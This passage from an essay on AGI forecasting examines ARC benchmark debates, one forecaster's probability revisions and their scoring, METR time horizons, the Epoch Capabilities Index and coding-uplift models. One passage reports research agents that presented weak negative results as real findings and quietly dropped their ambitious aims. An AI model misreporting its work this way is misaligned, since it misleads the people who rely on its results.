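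Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, question the value of ARC on different grounds. They compared models' ARC scores with their rankings on LMArena, where people choose between chatbot answers, and with their performance on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. The rankings differed considerably. They argue that evaluators should measure how widely and reliably a model performs across tasks instead of looking for a single underlying intelligence.

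Chollet would probably accept the comparison but not the conclusion, because he distinguishes skill from the ability to learn something new. The finding still matters for forecasts, because a high ARC score does not show that a model can do the wide range of work that most definitions of AGI require.

### What would distinguish reasoning from training near the test

Many sceptics no longer deny that these systems can reason. Chollet and colleagues credit reasoning models with some ability to handle new problems, but think this ability depends on what the model already knows in a way that human reasoning does not. They say a model works well where its training covers the subject and a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. They therefore interpret rising scores as the mastery of one such subject after another, and expect AGI to require new ideas.

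Kambhampati's group also regards o1 as a different kind of system from earlier language models, which it describes as approximate retrievers. If that is right, sceptics may have been correct in mid-2024 that ordinary language models needed a breakthrough. The breakthrough then came within months, from a company already building language models, which supports Scott Alexander's point that needing a new idea does not have to mean a long delay.

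eggsyntax emphasizes how often sceptics have named an ability that models lacked, only for the next generation to have it. In eggsyntax's view, Gary Marcus's writing contains many such claims, and the best-known sceptics have hardly changed their minds. Within four months of the 2024 essay, essentially all the specific evidence it had cited against general reasoning no longer applied to the best models. ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

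eggsyntax also accuses Kambhampati's group of moving the goalposts, because its paper on o1 gave new prominence to cost, guaranteed correctness and impossible problems. The complaint is fair where cost and guarantees are concerned, since an expensive and fallible reasoner can still reason. But longer problems and impossible goals are reasonable tests of whether a model understands the rules, and o1-preview did badly on both.

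Models have quickly overcome limits that sceptics named, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because general reasoning and targeted training would both raise scores. Once a sceptic publishes a test of a limit, companies have a reason to train for it and examples to train on. Low starting scores are equally ambiguous. Models did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 when each appeared, as sceptics would expect, but the designers set out to make tests that were easy for people and hard for current AI. A new test of this kind will start with low scores almost regardless of how general the models are.

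A better test would therefore start with a released model, such as Astra, and a general-purpose harness, both chosen before any problems are written. Researchers would then commission new kinds of problems, selecting them only because ordinary people can solve them, without checking how any AI system performs. They would publish no examples and would run the model once. The problems should differ from ARC in format as well as content, because a model trained on millions of grid games might do well on another grid game.

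If the model performed about as well as people across several such formats, training on problems similar to the test would no longer be a good explanation. If its score fell to a few percent on problems that people found no harder than ARC-AGI-3, the sceptics' account would become much more convincing. Corrêa and colleagues' tests on unrecognized planning domains and eggsyntax's tests on invented domains come closest to this design, and both sets of results favour general reasoning. But the planning domains came from a public competition, and the invented domains were simple.

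## One forecaster's probabilities before and after o1

eggsyntax ended *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* in June 2024 with five probabilities about language models. In November, after o1-preview had solved about half of the disguised Blocksworld problems, eggsyntax revised all five in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. The wording stayed the same, so it is possible to check how large each revision was, whether the numbers fit together, and how the forecasts turned out.

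| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | none (it came true) |
| Language models entirely on their own reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | 2.3 |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with Python and a simple loop, reaches 85% on ARC | 60% | 75% | 2.0 |
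| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | 90% | 3.0 |
| The current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | 2.2 |

The ARC competition's grand prize required a score of 85%. Eggsyntax used "hybrid system" to mean a system like Ryan Greenblatt's, in which GPT-4o wrote Python programs and an interpreter ran them.

### How strong the evidence had to be

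The ratios in the table are the new odds divided by the old ones. For the research item, the odds rose from 65:35 (about 1.9) to 80:20 (4), so eggsyntax treated the news as a little over twice as likely in a world where language models eventually do original AI research as in one where they never do. The ratio of 3 for the later generation is rough, because eggsyntax wrote the new probability as "90%?" and felt less sure of it than of the others. A revision to 85% would have given a ratio of 1.9, and one to 95% a ratio of 6.3.

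Ratios of 2 to 3 seem small for such a surprising result. Earlier models had solved fewer than 5% of the disguised problems, and eggsyntax had considered that failure some of the strongest evidence against general reasoning. The revisions also look small given the first item, continued improvement, which eggsyntax gave a 75% chance in June. Learning that an event with a 75% chance has happened can multiply any other probability by at most 1/0.75, or four thirds. That could have raised the last three items to 80%, 100% and 87%, and eggsyntax raised them to 75%, 90% and 80%. Continued improvement alone, which eggsyntax already expected, could therefore in principle have justified all three changes. Only the increase from 10% to 20% needed more evidence, since the limit there is 13%.

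The caution is reasonable, though, because three of the four revised items are about ARC, where o1-preview only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its big jump was on Blocksworld.

The research item also depends on more than general reasoning, so a modest revision to it can reflect quite a large change of mind about reasoning. Suppose language models have an 85% chance of eventually doing original research if they can reason in general, and a 30% chance if they can't. With these invented figures, eggsyntax's 65% corresponds to a 64% chance that models can reason in general, and the revised 80% corresponds to 91%. Moving from 64% to 91% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6.

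Only part of the change came from o1-preview. The errors in the scheduling paper had already weakened one of eggsyntax's three main pieces of evidence, and the ratios reflect everything eggsyntax learned in those months.

Another commenter worried that Blocksworld and ARC had been online for so long that o1-preview might just have had better examples to match. eggsyntax replied that most of the gain on Blocksworld remained when the researchers replaced the names with random strings. For ARC, eggsyntax conceded that nobody could tell, because o1-preview had not been run on the fully private test. The contamination worry therefore applies mostly to ARC, where the gain was unimpressive.

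eggsyntax had also said in June what would count as evidence in the other direction. If GPT-5 did not improve much at multi-step reasoning, the arguments of Chollet and Kambhampati would become stronger. Conservation of expected evidence requires a commitment like this, and it also applies to the months before GPT-5. If eggsyntax thought in June that a jump like o1-preview's had a one-in-five chance of happening by November, then four months without one should have lowered the research item from 65% to about 61%.

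### Whether the numbers fit together

If one generation of models with Python can reach 85% on ARC, the next generation presumably can too. The third and fourth items then divide the future into three cases:

| When models with Python first reach 85% on ARC | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In the next generation | 60% | 75% |
| In the generation after that | 15% | 15% |
| In neither | 25% | 10% |

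In June, eggsyntax's forecast gave the later generation a 15/40 chance (37.5%) of succeeding if the next one failed. In November that chance was 15/25 (60%). The numbers are consistent, but the update is odd. Someone who sees progress arrive sooner than expected would usually move some probability from the later generation to the next one. eggsyntax took all 15 points added to the next generation from the case in which both failed. The change implies that o1-preview's results were 2.5 times as likely if the later generation would be the first to succeed as if both would fail, but only 1.25 times as likely if the next generation would succeed as if the later one would be the first. eggsyntax thus treated the results mainly as evidence that models would succeed at all, and only slightly as evidence that they would succeed soon.

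eggsyntax's reasons for each number partly explain this. For the next generation, eggsyntax was tempted to go above 75% but did not know how much harder the private puzzles were than the public ones. For the generation after that, eggsyntax first explained in a comment on the June essay that progress might level off for lack of training data.

The list also implies a strong prediction about hybrids. In November, the forecaster gave models with tools a 90% chance of reaching the mark within two generations, and models on their own only a 20% chance of reaching it before hybrids. So there was at least a 70% chance that a hybrid would reach the mark first, within two generations. The corresponding minimum for June is 65%.

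### How the ARC forecasts turned out

The first item came true, although "as they scale" is open to dispute. Commenters thought o1-preview probably used the same underlying model as GPT-4o, with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, argued that nobody could have got o3's results by putting more computing power into GPT-4. A strict reader could therefore credit the gains to a new training method rather than scale. But more training counts as scaling too, and scores on both benchmarks have kept rising through several generations, so it would be unreasonable to mark the forecast wrong.

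Six weeks after the November revision, the preview version of o3 put the second item in doubt. Its more expensive run scored 87.5% and cost about $456,000 at the prices ARC Prize later used. The highest rival score ARC Prize mentioned was 81%, from a large combination of competition entries.

Whether language models "entirely on their own" had won depends on three details:

- For that score, o3 produced 1,024 samples per puzzle. Someone could call that a hybrid system, and eggsyntax had compared o1-preview's heavy use of computing power with Greenblatt's method.
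- The forecast neither allows nor forbids training on the public puzzles, as OpenAI had done with this version.
- The forecast refers to the "open leaderboard", which had a spending limit of $10,000, so only o3's cheaper run, at 75.7%, qualified. On this reading the race continued into 2025. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview at 87.5%, for a presumed $44 per puzzle.

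The most natural reading is that the forecast came true in December 2024, since o3 did not write and run Python programs as Greenblatt's system did. eggsyntax had also raised the probability to 20% mostly because the full version of o1 might already be close to the mark. That reason makes sense only if a reasoning model like o1 counts as a language model on its own. On that reading, the outcome with the highest probability on both lists, a hybrid winning the race, did not happen.

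Whether the third item came true depends on what counts as a generation. In a footnote, eggsyntax defined it as an increase in computing power roughly as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Companies no longer publish the figures needed to check this, so it is easier to go by model names. GPT-5.2 Pro has scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and Claude Opus 4.6 has scored 93.0%, so the forecast came true if later versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 count, whether or not anyone added Python and a loop. If the fourth item requires only that GPT-6 and Claude 5 can do what their predecessors did, it came true as well.

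eggsyntax had also tried to limit how much computing power a system could use, by allowing at most 10,000 calls to the model per puzzle. The limit made sense for systems like Greenblatt's, which called GPT-4o many times for fairly short answers. It hardly restricts a reasoning model. o3's expensive run used about a tenth of the allowed number, but each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and each puzzle cost $4,560. A limit in dollars would have kept its meaning much better.

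### What counts as original AI research

The research item is the most important for forecasts of AGI and the hardest to judge. In a footnote, eggsyntax said that the item was not "really operationalizable at all", that they would not have bet on either side at 65%, and that readers were welcome to ignore the number. The item also has no deadline, so the forecast can be settled only if it comes true.

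On a lenient reading, the prediction came true some time ago. By November 2024, eggsyntax already thought it plausible that o1 could do some original AI research with the right scaffolding, though the company Sakana's claim to have done this with older models seemed overblown. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several later successes. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that a major language-research conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. In 2026, agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model.

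These results are limited evidence of research ability. When a program can score every attempt, an agent can keep trying changes until one works, without ever deciding which question is worth asking or what would answer it. Peer review covers more of the work but is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers that take little effort to produce and announce only those accepted.

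Kirgis and colleagues therefore set a harder test, using the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so that AI agents could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of access to the model, additional computing power for experiments, and the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

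The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The first paper did get 3 out of 4 for originality. Both agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

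Grader bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, although the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures don't seem specific to one model or its scaffolding.

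Two projects are still a very small sample. An agent that could complete 30% of such projects would fail both of two independent attempts about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax argues that if models can do something unreliably now, they will probably do it reliably later. That argument applies only to tasks where models sometimes succeed, and they never succeeded in these experiments.

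They also bear on an exchange under the November essay. A commenter argued that language models had grown so quickly by using up a stock of writing that humanity took all of history to produce, and that success on toy problems would not carry over to the real world. eggsyntax sorted the commenter's predictions by whether they would help decide between their two views. Rising computing costs would not, because they would happen either way. But if systems built mainly on language models proved unable to do original machine-learning research, eggsyntax would move towards the commenter's view. The two rejected papers are some evidence of that inability, but only for the models of mid-2026, and the agents came much closer to doing research than anything available at the time of the exchange.

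The word "architecture" is also ambiguous. Today's leading systems are still language models, but Kambhampati's group considers reasoning models a different kind of system from those of June 2024. Another commenter was wary of generous scaffolding and compared it to the Egyptian army of 1973, which fought well while it could follow a rehearsed script and badly afterward. eggsyntax replied that the forecast meant general-purpose scaffolding, not software written for one task. The agents in the 2026 experiments used general-purpose scaffolding.

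So the research item remains unresolved. Agents have produced new methods and results, which is original work in a narrow sense, but there is no good evidence that they can answer an open question well enough to satisfy the people who know it best.

### Scoring the two lists

The third and fourth items came true. Everything else about the score depends on the second.

| Whether language models "on their own" got there first | Brier score, June 2024 | Brier score, November 2024 |
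|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.344 | 0.238 |
| No | 0.078 | 0.038 |
| Left out as too unclear | 0.111 | 0.036 |

Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. On the most natural reading, the June forecasts did worse than that and the November forecasts only slightly better. If o3 counts as a hybrid, both sets did very well. Interpreting this one forecast differently changes the June score more than fourfold. The table leaves out the first item because eggsyntax already knew the answer in November. The 75% that eggsyntax gave it in June scores 0.0625.

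The revision improved eggsyntax's score on every reading. But the third and fourth items both came true, so raising those two probabilities for any reason would have improved the score on them. Someone who had put both at 99% without looking at o1-preview would have beaten eggsyntax on those items, but that wouldn't show that 99% was the right level of confidence.

These three items all concern the same mark on the same benchmark, so they aren't separate tests of judgment either. The o3 result went a long way towards settling all three. By the June figures, the chance that the third and fourth would both come true was 60%, the same as for the third alone, because the fourth follows from the third. If the two had been independent, the chance would have been 45%. Checking whether eggsyntax's 75% forecasts come true about 75% of the time would take dozens of forecasts on unrelated subjects.

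### The date that the list leaves out

None of the five items gives a probability of AGI by any date. In November, eggsyntax concluded that the new evidence should move everyone towards language models scaling straight to AGI, "and therefore toward timelines being relatively short". To reach that conclusion from the list, a reader also has to estimate the chance of AGI by some year if language models are enough, and the chance if they are not. The two invented forecasters for 2035 both went from 65% to 80% on a similar question, but one's forecast of AGI rose by 7 points and the other's by 3.

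The later forecasts in *General Reasoning in LLMs* concern capabilities closer to AGI but still have no date. In it, eggsyntax gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research, and an 80% chance that they will be able to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people. If models that can do most cognitive tasks that well can also contribute to research, then models that contribute to research have about a 94% chance (80/85) of eventually matching most people on most cognitive tasks.

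Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power, so the 85% is not simply an increase on November's 80%. "Contributing meaningfully" is also easier than doing original research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. If that is accurate, it arguably counts as a meaningful contribution, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card does not mention it.

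In a December 2025 review of the June essay, eggsyntax assessed its two claims separately. The first was that people should be unsure whether language models can reason in general. In the review, eggsyntax thought this had been right at the time and was "still somewhat true", but that the evidence for general reasoning had become much stronger. The second claim, which eggsyntax wrote still stands, was that the answer has strong implications for timelines.

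The five forecasts could not have tested the second claim, and some of the essay's first readers already disagreed with it. One thought that language models were very bad at reasoning and that AGI would need another breakthrough as large as the transformer. That reader still expected AGI in roughly one to 15 years, because so much money was going into finding the breakthrough and only one researcher had to find it. Another pointed out that if some ingredient is missing, a smaller system that has it might become powerful sooner than the trend lines predict. o1-preview's success gave these readers a reason to change their minds about how AGI would arrive, but much less reason to change when they expected it.

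## From measured trends to dates

Most forecasters estimate a date by extending a measured trend until it reaches the level they think a milestone requires. They disagree mainly about how high that level is and whether progress on the measure carries over to real work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters rely most on the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures by how long tasks take human experts. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it works for two hours.

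METR starts with over a hundred software tasks, from jobs that take seconds to research problems that take a working day or more, and times skilled people doing them. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then runs each model about eight times on each task, usually inside a simple program that lets the model execute code. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written like this:

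P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so it should have completed 80% of ten-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric, 20% of tasks lasting a little over four hours. A model with a 50-minute horizon can therefore fail many short tasks and complete some long ones.

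Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR produced them using more than one version of its task set.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
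| Claude Mythos Preview (tested in March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The horizon's measured doubling time depends on the start date. The seven-month figure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) covers the whole period since 2019. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In the table, the horizon doubles seven and a half times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or once every four to five months.

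The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. The post attributes the speed to reinforcement learning, which at first used so little computing power that a company could multiply the amount many times over in a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all computing power, the amount it uses can grow only about as fast as the total.

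### Where the ruler runs out

METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. By early 2026 the best models solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of their ability. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. That range covers nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. In May METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

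The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The effect on a forecast depends on the kind of error. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same and a forecast would be off by one doubling. If the estimates for long tasks were too long and the measured times for short ones were right, the trend would look too steep, and a forecast's error would grow the further it extrapolated.

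METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also did not re-estimate the pre-2023 models with the revised task set, so nobody can compare the two versions over the whole period. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from changing the tasks partway through the series.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version of METR's measurements in November 2026. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,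 and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those numbers are second-hand but close to what the trend since 2024 would predict.

### What a point on the trend line shows

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to doubling times of seven months, four months, and two and a half months. Six months after the last measurement, a new model has a horizon 2.8 times as long, as expected if the doubling time is four months. If the probability of that result was 0.5 given a four-month doubling time and 0.2 given either of the others, the forecaster should update to 14%, 71% and 14%.

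The result makes the trend more credible, and it makes the faster and slower hypotheses less likely by the same amount. So the forecaster's median date stays the same, and the range of likely dates narrows. Only someone who had expected the slower trend has a reason to move the date earlier.

Measurement error weakens even this small update. A seven-month doubling time implies growth by a factor of 1.8 in six months, and a two-and-a-half-month doubling time implies a factor of 5.3. If METR's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, all three hypotheses fit the result fairly well. Distinguishing them requires results from several models over a year or more.

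In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, when even a four-month doubling time would have predicted under eight. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its confidence interval also includes eight hours, so this estimate alone is weaker evidence than it looks.

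### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using all the scores. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore gets a high ECI score even if nobody tested it on the easy ones. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

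According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year, which agrees well with METR's recent trend. This agreement is only modest confirmation, because both measures depend on tasks with checkable answers.

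Whether progress appears to have sped up beyond this can depend on which models are included in the graph. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic has its own version of the index, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration.

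Anthropic's public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and that adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of them.

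METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, this result lies above the old trend rather than on it. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Daniel Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the acceleration in benchmark trends and other observations, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier after the METR report.

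### From three hours to a month

To see how a trend becomes a date, take a model with an 80% horizon of three hours. That is a little less than the four hours that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/3, or about 56. The number of doublings is:

log₂(167/3) ≈ 5.8

This takes 23 months if each doubling takes four months and 41 months if each takes seven, a difference of a year and a half. The starting point hardly matters here, because starting from four hours instead of three would save less than half a doubling.

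The ability to complete month-long tasks is not AGI, and it may not be enough for an Automated Coder either. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon required for this from three years of work to one. His colleague Eli Lifland had put it at 125 years. The table extends the calculation to those levels and adds a hypothetical case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

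| 80% horizon required | Doublings from 3 hours | 4 months each | 7 months each | 4 months at first, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | 23 months | 41 months | 18 months |
| One working year | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months | 25 months |
| 125 working years | 16.3 | 65 months | 114 months | 33 months |
| No finite horizon is enough | unlimited | never | never | 40 months |

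Kokotajlo's change from three years to one removed only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimate of the doubling time. Even the difference between one year and 125 is just seven doublings, which take over two years on a steady trend and about eight months on the accelerating one.

The last column is the subject of a long argument. The AI Futures Project expects the trend to become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. It reasons that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because people never overtake it, and that steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. Kokotajlo illustrates this with two lines, which show how well an AI and a person do on the same problem as they spend more time on it. The AI does better at first, but the person gains more from each extra hour and eventually overtakes it. The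 AI's horizon is the time at which the lines cross. As AI gets better at using extra time, the lines cross later, and if the AI's line becomes as steep as the person's, they never cross.

A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's account of the model disagreed with this approach. The physicist argued that a programmer does perhaps ten years of programming in a career, so an AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Chess programs, the physicist added, have kept improving long after they surpassed every human player, and they have never solved infinitely long puzzles. Another reader replied that mice could not do some human tasks in any amount of time, and that some tasks a future AI could do might likewise be impossible for people.

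As Kokotajlo pointed out, the model can represent both positions. The physicist can keep a steady exponential and lower the required horizon. But METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish between the positions until long after a forecaster has had to pick a date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, for example, the next three take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months, which is too close to three doublings of four months for the measurements to separate them sooner.

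### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model builds this kind of extrapolation into a simulation of AI research. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the computation, it doubles effective compute. The simulation projects growth in chips and in the number of researchers. In it, AI systems also do more of the research as they improve, which speeds up later progress.

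To produce a date, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Until August 2026, this estimate came from the time horizon. The group then added two more methods because people disagreed so much about the required horizon and about whether doubling times would get shorter.

The group's favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 2x means they get through twice as much work. Forecasters enter today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates when AI could do all the coding by itself. The uplift required for this milestone is easier to think about than the required time horizon, because uplift is closer to the milestone's definition.

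The revenue method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder, and the model converts that guess into a capability level. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on factors such as prices and how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year for the current rate. A hundredfold increase would take two years at the old rate and a little over two and a half at sixfold.

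Each forecaster weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and the model combines them. Kokotajlo found that all three gave him basically the same date, and he took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is probably only a small reason, because he chose the inputs to all three himself. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but it admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. The methods also share the simulation and its assumptions about chips and researchers, so if those are wrong, all three dates will be wrong.

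### Kokotajlo's uplift estimate

The group also published a simpler version that anyone can work out by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The model subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so an uplift of 1.5x is an improvement of 0.5.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

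log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time. The 8-month doubling time and the 10x requirement are invented, and the other values appear in the group's discussion.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 |
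| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 4.2 | 34 |
| Automated Coder needs 10x | 3.2 | 16 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 |

The requirement affects the forecast date least; raising it from 10x to 32x adds nine months. Today's uplift has the largest effect because the evidence for it ranges so widely. An estimate of 1.04x gives a date two and a half years later than an estimate of 4x. This is a little surprising, since today's uplift is the only input about the present.

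The table also understates the disagreement, because today's uplift and its growth rate are not really separate inputs. Kokotajlo's doubling time starts from surveys in which Anthropic employees put their uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. Uplift minus one had grown from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three and a half doublings, or one every two months. He raised this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, released near the end of the period, was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. A sceptic who thinks the true uplift is now 1.2x has rejected the surveys, and so has little reason to accept a doubling time based on them. Starting from 1.2x, a doubling time of eight months gives an answer of 53 months, compared with 33 for a doubling time of five.

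The full model gives similar results without assuming a fixed doubling time. Its doubling times get shorter as AI takes over more kinds of coding, but the trend stays close to exponential until an Automated Coder is near. Its median required uplift is 32x. Kokotajlo used 20x because a company can also get coding done by using AI wastefully, which the model does not include.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

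Measuring uplift means finding out how long the same work would have taken without AI, which METR has tried to do with experiments. In its first trial, in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on issues where they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

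That result concerned the tools of early 2025. A later METR study found uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the developers it helps most are the least willing to work without it.

Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave a much higher figure, a geometric mean of 4x. A geometric mean multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, so 2x and 8x average to 4x, and a few huge answers raise the result less than they would raise an ordinary average. These respondents used the best models every day, which METR's volunteers did not. But they were judging their own employer's product, and they had to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, which METR's first trial showed people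 can do badly. They may also have counted work they would not otherwise have done, such as an extra chart or a quick prototype, at the full time it would have taken by hand.

A constant bias would affect the level of uplift more than its growth. If employees always reported uplift minus one as three times its true value, the doubling time would not change. The growth would be an illusion only if employees exaggerated more and more over those seven months, which is possible when people were very excited about AI coding.

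By November, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to METR's informal polls and interviews at the company. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the simple formula, an uplift of 12x would leave only four months until an Automated Coder. But METR estimated that, for the company as a whole, models were improving about twice as fast as before.

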